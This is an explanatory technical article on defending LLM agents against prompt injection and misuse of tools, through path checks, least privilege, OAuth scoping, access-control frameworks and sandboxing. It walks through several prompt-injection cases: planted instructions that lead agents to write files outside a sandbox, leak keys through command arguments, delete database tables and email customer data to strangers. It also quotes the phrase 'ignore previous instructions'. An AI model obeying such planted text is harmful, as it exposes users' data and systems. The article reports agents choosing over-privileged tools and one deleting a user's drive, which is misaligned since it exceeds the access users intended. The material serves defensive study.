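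The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in a plugin that runs Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. Helper functions on the host move files into and out of the sandbox. In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, the download helper was labelled as a tool the model could call, which Microsoft says was an accident. The model could therefore choose where on the host to save a file, and nothing checked the path. An attacker could use prompt injection to exploit this and run code outside the sandbox. MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. In the same record, a 9 February assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no known exploitation.

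Microsoft fixed the flaw by removing the label, which took the function out of the registry. The model could then no longer call it, and that was enough to break the attack. For developers who call the function from their own code, Microsoft also added a check that resolves the path to canonical form and requires it to be within a permitted directory. If the agent doesn't need a function, removing it from the registry is better than adding a check, because a check can be written incorrectly. Teams that use frameworks with such labels should list every function the model can call, because a single misplaced label is easy to overlook.

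The upload helper accepted any path on the host, so a planted instruction could make the agent copy credentials into the sandbox. This affected both the Python and .NET versions, which may explain why the advice differs. Microsoft's article lists .NET versions before 1.71.0 as affected by CVE-2026-25592, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, also lists Python versions before 1.39.3. A Python team that read only the article could conclude that it was safe. Microsoft describes the upload protections as opt-in, so even a team that has upgraded should check that they are on. A team that can't upgrade can add a filter that checks the file paths in calls to both functions against an allowlist.

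### Why an allowlist is sounder than a blocklist

An allowlist rejects any input its author did not anticipate, whereas a blocklist lets it through. MDN notes that this difference is especially important when someone is deliberately crafting the input, as an attacker will look for the cases the author missed. If an allowlist is too narrow, a legitimate request fails and somebody complains, but a gap in a blocklist causes no trouble until an attacker finds it.

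Blocklists work even less well on ordinary language than on Python. David C advises developers to be wary of filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways. The NSA still recommends scanning model and tool output for disallowed keywords, among other filters. Such a scan takes little compute and may catch crude attempts, so it is a reasonable extra layer, but a company shouldn't rely on it.

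An allowlist that names a permitted program but doesn't restrict its arguments can still let an attacker steal data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes this flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it could run one network diagnostic command without approval. Planted instructions could make the agent send out secrets, such as API keys, through that command's arguments.

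The same applies to programs that an agent can start as MCP servers. After AutoJack, Microsoft (2026) recommended an allowlist for these programs, but a list that included a shell would provide very little protection, since a shell can start almost any other program.

Someone also has to write an allowlist and keep it up to date. This is easy for a handful of folders and harder for the features of a query language. It is impossible for the text of a customer email, because nobody can list every acceptable message.

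### When a valid call does the wrong thing

Suppose a planted instruction in a ticket leads the support agent to call its email tool with a stranger's valid address, a short subject and another customer's payment history in the body. The call passes every check described so far because it parses correctly, its types and lengths are right, and no part of the message is executed as code. The email system then sends the data, using a permission the company deliberately gave the agent.

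This call is well formed but misuses a right. OWASP's separate list of the ten main risks for agents, which Microsoft has summarised, similarly lists misuse of legitimate tools apart from unexpected code execution. Older software has the same problem. OWASP's advice on SQL injection warns that an attacker can replace one legal value with another that the application is allowed to access but the attacker is not. In the support agent's payment tool, customer numbers 1041 and 1042 are both valid whole numbers, so a parameterised query will fetch either customer's records.

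A tool can prevent some of this misuse if it knows who is making the request. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server may give the model an identifier for something it has stored, such as a shopping basket, which the model includes in later calls. The MCP specification advises that such an identifier is "a name, not a capability", meaning that having it should not be enough to open the basket. A server with authenticated users should therefore check the caller's authorisation every time it receives the identifier.

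Better still, the developer can have code set some arguments instead of the model. The payment tool could get the customer number from the ticketing system, and the email tool could send only to the address on file for the person who opened the ticket. A planted instruction then can't change either value. This works only if the ticketing system has established who that person is, and it makes some legitimate requests harder, such as sending an invoice to a customer's accountant.

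The model still has to write the body of the email, and a message to the right customer may contain data about someone else. The MCP specification recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user before the call, partly to prevent such leaks. An employee handling one ticket may well notice the wrong name in an email, but is less likely to notice it after approving a hundred routine messages. An automatic check would need information about which data the message contains and who may see it, which the tool's schema doesn't provide.

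### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it encourages developers to expect an equally complete cure. A prompt has no equivalent of a parameterised query, so training, labels on outside text and detectors can lower the risk but may never remove it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past such defences. Attackers have repeatedly beaten them so far, which supports the conjecture but doesn't prove that every future defence will fail.

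This argument concerns text entering the model. The comparison with SQL injection is much closer for the model's output. If a framework pastes a model's value into a database command, the result is ordinary SQL injection, and a parameterised query prevents it no matter what the model has read. The search flaw in Semantic Kernel was the same mistake with Python in place of SQL. OWASP's advice to validate output is therefore compatible with David C's warning. Prompt injection has no cure, and parameterised queries do not change that, but developers still need them to prevent SQL injection.

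The history of SQL injection also bears on what frameworks should do. According to David C, the attack was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few protected them. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

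If better defaults made the difference, framework developers can do a good deal about malformed calls without waiting for more robust models. The search flaw in Semantic Kernel was in a default filter, which many developers would have used without examining it. Safe defaults will help less with misused rights, because whether an email should go to a particular person depends on the request, which a framework's developers can't know in advance.

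## Least privilege for agents: identities, credentials and database rights

A well-formed call can do damage only if the account behind it has permission to carry it out. The support agent could email one customer's payment history to a stranger because the company had given it access to every customer's payment records and let it email any address. The next defence is to give the agent fewer permissions.

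The classic statement of least privilege, from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. The principle suits agents well because it limits the damage whether a harmful call began with an attacker, a misread ticket or a badly trained model.

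Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary application. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does, so they can choose its permissions in advance and show the code to a reviewer. An agent's task isn't known until a user describes it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different rights, and its context may by then contain text from outsiders. Clearing the context before working out the new rights is secure, but the agent loses the information it has gathered so far.

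Companies usually avoid the problem by granting every permission at the start. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, describes agents that have access to all the tools their role might need, whatever the task. When a customer asks the support agent about opening hours, the agent can still use the customer database, the mailbox and the script runner. Permissions also tend to accumulate. *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP systems, points out that developers request new permissions for new features and keep them after retiring those features.

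### How much excess access agents have

The best measurements come from public code and from the permissions that products request. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) identified 272 servers that use SQL databases among records of 10,862 MCP servers, and retrieved the code of 254. They compared the database privileges requested in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions requested a higher class of privilege than the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers requested root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of these servers only read and insert rows. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account for reading three tables of metadata. They also found working passwords or connection details in the code of 46 servers.

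The 81.5% figure describes what the instructions request, and a careful company can grant less. It could also be too high, because some servers build queries at run time that the researchers could not see in the code. But many people who install a server will follow its instructions, so the figure is a reasonable warning about default setups.

Commercial products have had the same problem. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, examined connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found six that requested more permissions than their advertised tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only tools for reading email, but its permissions covered 50 operations, including some that change or delete email. Permissions covering 32 would have been enough. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested nothing extra. Either company may have changed its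 connectors since then.

Excess permissions were a problem before agents. OAuth is a standard that lets one application use a person's account in another without learning the password. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a study in which 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web requested unnecessary permissions. The studies counted different things, so this figure doesn't show that agents are four times worse. But an excess permission probably matters more for an agent, because text in an email or a ticket can lead the agent to use it.

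Agents also choose powerful tools when weaker ones would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could complete it, three of which had higher privileges than necessary. The researchers made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. Six models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Failures made high-privilege choices more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the exact rates matter less than the effect of failures, which are common in production.

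Telling a model about its tools' privileges helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and added each tool's privilege to its description. This reduced the use of high-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. In the best result, which also used an instruction to prefer low privileges, the share of tasks completed without a high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to only 51.1%. Removing a powerful tool that a task doesn't need is safer than asking the model not to use it.

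Users have also lost data because agents had excess rights. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) cites a December 2025 report in The Register that Google's coding tool Antigravity had wiped a user's entire D drive. Coding work rarely requires the right to delete a whole drive. An agent with access only to its project folder could still have destroyed the project, but the user's other files would have survived.

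Christodorescu and colleagues also list violations of least privilege in attacks on Microsoft Copilot and on the coding agents Devin and Cursor. In all three cases, they also found a failure to control where data could flow. Narrower rights would have reduced what these agents could leak, but would not have blocked the channels through which data leaked.

### Whose identity the agent uses

A system can limit rights only if it can identify who is making a request. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity to which a system grants rights a "principal", and note that this makes the principal the unit of accountability. A company has to decide which principal its agent will act as.

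The simplest choice is for the agent to act as the user. Existing access rules then apply unchanged, so an employee who can't open payroll records can't reach them through the agent. But the agent also gets the employee's other permissions, most of which are irrelevant to the task. Its actions are logged under the employee's name, even though the employee may not have chosen them. It is also unclear whose identity the agent should use when no employee is involved, such as when a ticket arrives at night.

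A shared service account is easy to set up and works at any hour, but it needs enough rights for everyone it serves, which makes the agent a confused deputy. AWS guidance lists a related mistake: if the agent does not pass on the user's identity, other services can't apply that user's limits, and every call runs with the agent's permissions. Sharing one account among several agents makes this worse because, as Ma and colleagues point out, they all appear to the database as one principal. If a reporting tool deletes a table, the deletion looks like a permitted action by an authorised account.

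The agent can instead have its own identity and receive delegated rights from a user for each request. The receiving system can then check and log both the agent and the user. The company can also disable a misbehaving agent without locking out an employee. This is the best of the three arrangements for an agent that serves many people, but every system along the route has to check both identities and pass them on, and many do not. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that MCP servers widely reuse an earlier authorisation without checking that the current caller is the one who obtained it.

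An agent therefore needs both its own account and a link to the user. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving the agent a managed identity, which is an account whose credentials the cloud platform manages, and basing its access on the agent's role. Without a link to the user, this is still a service account, even though only one agent uses it.

### Combining the user's, the agent's and the task's rights

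A useful target for each request is:

effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights

The symbol ∩ means that a right counts only if it appears in all three sets. Suppose an employee uses the support agent to handle the ticket from customer 1041, who was charged twice in March. The fraud team also uses the agent, so the agent's account can read that team's notes.

| Right | Employee has it | Agent has it | Ticket needs it | Result |
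|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer 1041's payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email customer 1041 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read customer 1042's payments | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Refund customer 1041's second charge | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read the fraud team's notes on customer 1041 | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

Each set blocks something the other two would allow. The user's rights stop the employee from reading the fraud team's notes through the agent. The agent's rights leave the refund to a person. The task's rights stop a planted instruction from reaching customer 1042, whose records the employee and the agent can both normally read. The result can never be larger than the smallest set, so making one set too large by mistake does limited harm if the others are narrow.

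At night, the user is the customer who opened the ticket. The company can treat that customer as entitled to see only their own record, which makes the first set very small.

The user's and agent's rights can come from ordinary account systems, but something has to work out which rights the task needs. If a model does this after reading the ticket, an instruction planted there can influence the result. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that limits the rights available to the whole task before the model reads any files or tool output. Any sub-agent given part of the work can receive only rights within that limit.

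This order works when a trusted employee writes the request. It works less well for the support agent, because its request is a ticket written by an outsider. Ordinary code should set the rights for each ticket from facts that the ticket's text can't change, such as the logged-in sender's customer number and the ticket's category. A billing ticket could give the agent access to that customer's payments for the past year. Noyan's design is similar. It combines a limit on each role's permissions with a classifier that identifies the task, and adds a list of permissions that an agent may never hold together. Reading customer records and emailing arbitrary addresses would be a good combination to put on that list.

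An agent's rights should also end with the task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping to least privilege over an agent's lifetime. An agent could pass every check while handling a customer's ticket on Monday and still have access to that customer's data on Friday, when it reads a hostile message from someone else.

### Delegated tokens and MCP authorisation

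Most services that support delegation use OAuth. The user logs in to the service and approves a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as "read calendar". The service then issues an access token, which the agent's software sends with each request. The service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request.

OAuth scopes are too coarse to express what a task needs. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope can allow an agent to make transfers but can't limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), lets a request include such details, but each call then needs its own authorisation, which in practice means the user must confirm every step. *Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a system that derives the permitted operations from the user's description of the task, so the user wouldn't have to approve each one. However,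 *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that descriptions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could lead to a broader permission than the user intended.

Tokens should also expire quickly. Saltzer and Schroeder advised caution about any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier access check, because the person's rights may have changed since. A token is such a remembered result. If a company removes an employee's access at noon and the agent's token lasts until evening, the agent may keep using rights the employee no longer has. A shorter lifetime narrows this gap and makes a stolen token less useful, but requires more frequent renewals. It does little against prompt injection, where the token's scope matters more, because an agent can copy a great deal of data in five minutes.

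It also helps to keep real credentials away from the agent, because a planted instruction can't make it reveal a credential it has never had. In Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope system, the agent receives only a session token. A separate checker compares each call with the permissions the user has granted. If the call is allowed, the checker attaches the user's real credential and forwards the call.

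MCP recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when the agent needs them, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). These scopes limit what the agent's application may ask of an MCP server. Ma and colleagues point out that the server then connects to the database with its own credential. A user could therefore approve a read-only scope for a server that holds a superuser password, so the company has to limit permissions on both connections.

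Frameworks don't fill this gap by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not check whether each call is authorised. A developer who has chosen the support agent's tools still has to add a check that the agent may open this customer's record for the ticket it is handling.

Standards for agent identity are less mature than OAuth itself. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* describes a proposal to add agent-specific credentials, and precise limits on what each agent may do, to OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. There is also no agreed way to judge such systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests measuring the share of attacks prevented, along with wrongly refused requests, the burden on users, delay and compatibility with a company's existing identity systems.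 This is sensible because employees will find ways around an access system that blocks too much of their work.

### Limiting what the database will do

Database rights deserve particular attention because a single command can destroy or expose a lot of data. On a test system, Ma and colleagues gave an MCP server for reporting a credential with administrative rights, although it only needed to read data. When they placed adversarial text in the model's context, the server sent a command that deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command, and the audit log recorded it as an administrative operation by the authenticated account.

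A read-only role would have prevented the deletion. The company creates a database account that can read certain tables but can't change anything, and the agent connects with it. This database control takes the least work to set up and should be the default for any agent that only answers questions. It doesn't stop the agent from reading too much, so the support agent could still fetch every customer's payment records and email them out.

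Row-level security limits which rows an account can see. The database adds a condition to every query, such as "only rows for customer 1041". If the model writes a query for all payments, it gets back only that customer's payments. Trusted code must set the customer for each ticket, and the model's queries must not be able to change that setting. PostgreSQL does not apply row-level security to superusers, so the control would not restrict a PostgreSQL server that connects as one.

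A restricted view is a saved query that an account can use in place of the underlying table. The support agent's view could show each payment's date and amount but omit the card number. This limits the damage even when the agent is dealing with the right customer, since the model can't email a card number it has never received.

Agents that have to make changes should do so through a separate write path. The agent reads through its read-only account and requests a change by calling a narrow function that runs under another credential. For the support agent, such a function might refund one payment, once, up to the amount the customer paid. The company can also require an employee's approval before the function runs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended such designs, which they called "separation of privilege," because one mistake or deception isn't enough to open a lock that needs two keys held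 by different people.

These controls also help where narrow tools are impractical, as with the agent that answers analysts' questions. With a read-only role, row-level security and suitable views, the model can write any query, but the database returns only data the account is allowed to read. A very slow query could overload the database, so the account also needs limits on query time and resource use.

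The main drawback of least privilege is the administrative work. Each server needs its own account, and someone has to keep the roles and views up to date as the data changes. Many MCP servers make companies less likely to do this work, because they accept whatever connection details the company already uses or come with advice to use a key with broad rights.

Ma and colleagues built MAP for companies that can't easily separate their accounts. It runs inside the operating system and gives each MCP server process one of three ceilings: read-only, write or administration. When a process sends a query, MAP identifies the process, reads the query's first keyword and blocks the query if it exceeds the ceiling. The server and the database need no changes. The researchers ran 123 working servers under MAP, and the legitimate operations they tried still succeeded. When they repeated the deletion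 test with a read-only ceiling, MAP blocked the command before it reached the database. MAP added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%.

MAP has a narrower use than these results might suggest. Its design assumes that the MCP server and the database run on the same machine, which is often untrue in a large company. It can't tell one table from another, so a read-only server may still read everything its credential allows. It also lets through messages in formats it does not recognise, so a company would have to check that MAP recognises the formats its software uses. Ma and colleagues describe a separate account with minimal rights as a strong baseline. MAP makes more sense as a second check behind such accounts than as a reason to keep sharing one account.

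### Calculating the permissions for a task

Restricting a database account is fairly easy when the agent has one job. An agent with access to email, calendars and files needs different permissions for different requests, and MiniScope calculates which ones.

It begins with each service's public documentation, which shows which operations each OAuth scope allows. If everything that one scope allows is also allowed by another, MiniScope places the first below the second in a hierarchy. The agent then submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all. Formally, it minimises

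Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it does not, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows. At least one selected scope must cover each planned call.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than necessary. Suppose a task needs operations A and B. One scope allows A and two unrelated operations. Another, the only one that allows B, allows four operations, including A. The separate method picks the first scope for A and the second for B, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7 operations, counting A twice. The solver picks only the second, for a total of 4. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one possible route through the hierarchy.

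If the plan needs scopes the user has not granted, MiniScope prompts the user to approve them. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user wants to reply to an email that contains a planted request to delete it. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests full mailbox access, and the user has a chance to notice that a reply shouldn't require this.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, where it added 1–6% to the time a request took. In the tests that involved several applications, MiniScope raised the average from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, whereas asking GPT-5 to choose the permissions raised it to 20.5 seconds. The language models were also less accurate, with proprietary models finding the minimal permissions in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. This is a good reason to leave the calculation to a conventional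 solver, which also costs less to run and gives the same answer each time.

The solver's answer is minimal only in the number of operations it allows, so a scope that allows ten harmless kinds of reading ranks worse than one that allows a single kind of deletion. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another measure, and most companies should. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the minimal set is unique, so two sets that tie could expose quite different data.

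MiniScope also depends on the person who approves its requests. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. That is fewer prompts than asking about each operation separately, but still a lot. Letting people write their own rules in advance may not solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Their rules blocked less overreach than either approving actions one at a time or using an automatic mode. In a company, it would make more sense for administrators to set the permissions for common tasks and leave only unusual requests to employees.

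Nor does MiniScope prevent misuse within a scope. Once the agent may send email, an attacker can try to change the recipient.

### Rules based on where information came from

Mandatory access control addresses part of this gap. An administrator sets rules for the whole system, and users and programs can't waive them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents in a framework called SEAgent.

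SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. Agents and document stores get labels too. SEAgent records the path information takes between tools and agents, and checks this path against its rules before each tool call. One rule blocks a call if unfiltered outside information could have influenced it and the tool writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. A rule can also require the user's approval instead of blocking the call. The user can approve that path permanently, so only the outright blocks are mandatory.

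Attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplace tasks with planted instructions, succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure the effect on useful work. SEAgent wrongly blocked no tasks that used one or two tools and 5.13% of those that used three or more. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory component switched on, the average share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. The drop was much larger for two-tool tasks, from 74.39% to 50%.

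These results are encouraging, but the 0% depends on the labels and rules suiting the job. For the support agent, every ticket is unfiltered information from outside, and every reply is an email that the ticket has influenced. The rule blocks all the agent's replies if the company labels email as moderately sensitive, but if the company labels it as low in sensitivity, the rule no longer stops a planted instruction from triggering an email. A rule on the recipient's address would work better, and SEAgent supports such rules, but someone has to write them for each tool.

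SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default, for the same reason that an allowlist is safer than a blocklist. A company that adopts SEAgent's design should consider switching to that default, at least for tools that change data or send it out.

### When agents influence one another

Several agents with narrow rights can together do what one agent with broad rights could. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before a company deploys its agents. Least privilege limits what each identity can access, while "least autonomy" also covers what an agent might achieve through other agents it can influence.

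Parisel first measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure:

distance = F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering both belong to a division at depth 1. F is 1.75 for highly sensitive resources, so the distance between one in finance and one in engineering is 1.75 × 2^−3, or about 0.22. Two such resources that share only the company are 0.875 apart.

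One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The analysis keeps only links whose span reaches a threshold the company chooses. A system then satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. First, no agent's reach, including that of agents it can influence, exceeds a set distance. Second, the company has approved every remaining link. Third, no group of agents can combine approval powers, or access to areas the company wants to keep separate, in a forbidden way.

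The example sets the maximum distance at 0.5. One agent can write audit evidence and read legal records, which are 0.875 apart, so its own permissions exceed the limit. Two other agents pass the distance test. The first writes the evidence for a review, and the second reads that evidence and decides whether to give the first access to a resource. Each has a reach of about 0.22, and someone reviewing their permissions separately could easily approve both. The model flags the pair because the agent seeking access can influence the agent that grants it.

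A help desk could create the same problem by adding a second agent to approve refunds. If the refund agent relies on the support agent's ticket notes, text planted by a customer could pass through those notes and affect the decision, even though the support agent has no permission to issue refunds.

Parisel's theory has no empirical test yet, so nobody knows how many real problems it would find or how many false alarms it would raise. False alarms seem likely, because it treats every communication channel as two-way. It also sets the distance between reading a file and deleting it at zero, so it is a poor guide to how much harm an action can do. The company has to supply the map of resources, the sensitivity labels and both limits, and keep them current. If the company has only a few agents, its security team could probably find the worst combinations by listing which agents write what others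 read, and which of them approve anything.

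## Isolating the host: sandboxes, network limits and the agent's own process

Narrow database rights don't protect the machine the agent runs on. A refund script that runs inside the framework's process can still read every credential there. Isolation limits which files, programs and network addresses code can reach. If a check on a tool call fails, the harmful action can affect only what the sandbox exposes.

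Sandbox designers often assume the code inside is hostile. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on Macs and treats the agent as an attacker with full control of the sandbox, whether because of a planted instruction or the model's own error. Such a sandbox has two boundaries. The host boundary protects the host's files and programs, and the network boundary keeps data in the sandbox from leaking out and the agent from attacking other people's systems.

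### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

Programs open files, start processes and use the network by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, runs code as an ordinary process on the host, under rules that the kernel enforces. A container comes with a packaged copy of the software it needs and has its own view of files, processes and the network. Both use the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the code escape.

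gVisor, which companies can add to containers, handles most system calls in a separate program. Hostile code would have to defeat that program before it could do much to the real kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and code that takes over this kernel still has to escape from the software that runs the virtual machine. Amazon's cloud service uses a microVM system called Firecracker for untrusted code, as Prasakis notes.

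The table combines strength ratings from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* with approximate start-up times that Wang and Zheng (2026) give in *Sandlock*.

| Type | Kernel | Strength | Start-up time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (bubblewrap) | The host's | Good | 30 ms | A kernel flaw could let code out |
| Container (Docker) | The host's | Depends on setup | 300 ms | The same, plus images to maintain |
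| Container with gVisor | The host's, behind gVisor | Excellent if set up correctly | 200 ms | Slow file operations, and some tools may not work |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Its own | Excellent if set up correctly | 100 ms | Needs hardware virtualisation and more management |

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, an operating-system sandbox that starts in about 6 ms, so they have a reason to emphasize start-up time. Start-up time does matter for a coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, but much less for the support agent, which spends most of its time waiting for the model.

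gVisor's cost also depends on the work. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports on a healthcare deployment where gVisor added 2–5 ms to each new connection, while the model took 500–3,000 ms to respond. Sequential file reads were 20–40% slower, which made little difference to the agent's response time. But Anthropic warns that programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. gVisor is therefore a reasonable choice for a help desk and a poor one for an agent that compiles software all day.

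The ranking by strength is less settled than it looks in the table. Anthropic points out that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends on the software that runs it and emulates its hardware. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares. For an agent that runs code on a server with customer data, a microVM still seems worth the trouble, because it starts quickly and a flaw in its kernel doesn't directly expose the host.

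### Why files and the network both need limits

A sandbox that restricts only files lets the agent send out anything it can read, such as a developer's SSH keys. One that restricts only the network lets the agent change programs or settings on the host in ways that could later give it network access. Anthropic gives both reasons in its documentation for Claude Code's sandbox. By default, commands in that sandbox can write only to the working folder and a few other places, but can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Until a company blocks those reads, the network limit is the main protection for the credentials.

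The usual way to limit the network is to give the sandbox no connection of its own and send all its traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist before forwarding the request. Most database drivers ignore proxy settings, so in Claude Code's sandbox they can't connect even to a permitted host. Developers can exclude a command from the sandbox to get it working, but the command then runs with the developer's full access.

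Wang and Zheng explain that an allowlist of IP addresses and ports is necessary but too coarse, because an attacker's endpoint may share an address with a legitimate service. Sandlock can also restrict the host name, path and type of request, so a company could let an agent download from a service but not upload to it. To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, a proxy has to decrypt it. Claude Code's proxy doesn't do this by default and relies on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic recommends a decrypting proxy for companies that need stronger guarantees. That proxy can read everything the agent sends, including passwords, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base and needs careful protection.

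### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

The proxy can also hold the agent's credentials and add them to outgoing requests, as MiniScope's checker does, so the sandbox never has to contain them.

Many programs won't start without a key, so Claude Code can give them a placeholder. Its proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key on requests to permitted hosts, and has to decrypt the traffic to do so. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design based on microVMs, has stricter rules. Its proxy adds the real key only for exact hosts and only in one request header. It blocks the placeholder and the real key anywhere else in traffic it can read. It also removes the real key from responses, because a service that repeated the request in its reply would otherwise give the agent the key.

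A proxy can restrict how the agent uses a credential as well as hide it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one such proxy in the web version of Claude Code. The proxy checks that the agent is sending code changes only to the branch set for the task, then attaches the GitHub token.

The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while the environment installs its software and removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This is simpler than a proxy and probably safer, but it doesn't help if the task needs a credential. The support agent, for example, needs database access to read a ticket's payment history.

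Copies of secrets inside the sandbox can defeat any of these arrangements. A project folder often contains configuration files with API keys, so even read-only access to the folder can expose them. Anthropic suggests giving the agent only the source files it needs.

### Isolating the framework itself

A sandbox around the scripts an agent runs does not isolate the agent framework itself. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) operate outside it. Anthropic says this sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs and recommends putting the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program.

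A June 2026 source-code audit shows why the framework's own code needs a boundary. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw, Nanobot and PicoClaw. Every stage of these programs, from the code that builds the prompt to the code that checks permissions, runs with all the rights of the user who starts them, so there is no internal boundary to contain a fault in any one stage. The researchers describe such agents as working this way but did not measure it, and they tested only OpenClaw.

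Researchers collected 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and kept the 446 for which they could recover vulnerable JavaScript or TypeScript code. Of these, 12 were critical and 134 were high in severity. The most common class was authorisation bypass, with 77 cases, followed by path traversal with 31 and command injection with 30.

The researchers then wrote rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, using the 229 earlier advisories, and tested the rules on the 217 later ones. The new rules raised the share of flaws detected from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL. The scoring was generous, because a scanner got credit for a warning anywhere in a file that the fix had changed. On OpenClaw's current code, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. The researchers checked 50 by hand and found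 that 6 (12%) matched the flaw the rule was meant to find. The high detection rates may therefore be partly due to rules that flag a lot of harmless code.

The advisories are better evidence than the scanner results. One agent accumulated hundreds of confirmed flaws in three and a half months, though a popular open-source project also attracts more people looking for flaws. Zhang and colleagues argue that a missing check matters more in an agent than in an ordinary program because the agent already has access to the shell, the files and the stored credentials. Attackers could exploit some of the flaws without any text reaching the model, so a model that refused every harmful request would not prevent those attacks.

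Companies that build on a framework such as LangChain have more control than OpenClaw's users, because the developer decides which rights the program gets. The support agent could run under its own account in a microVM that contains only the framework and the files it needs. An attacker who exploited a flaw like the one in LangGraph's checkpoint loader would then gain control of the microVM and its connections, but not the rest of the server.

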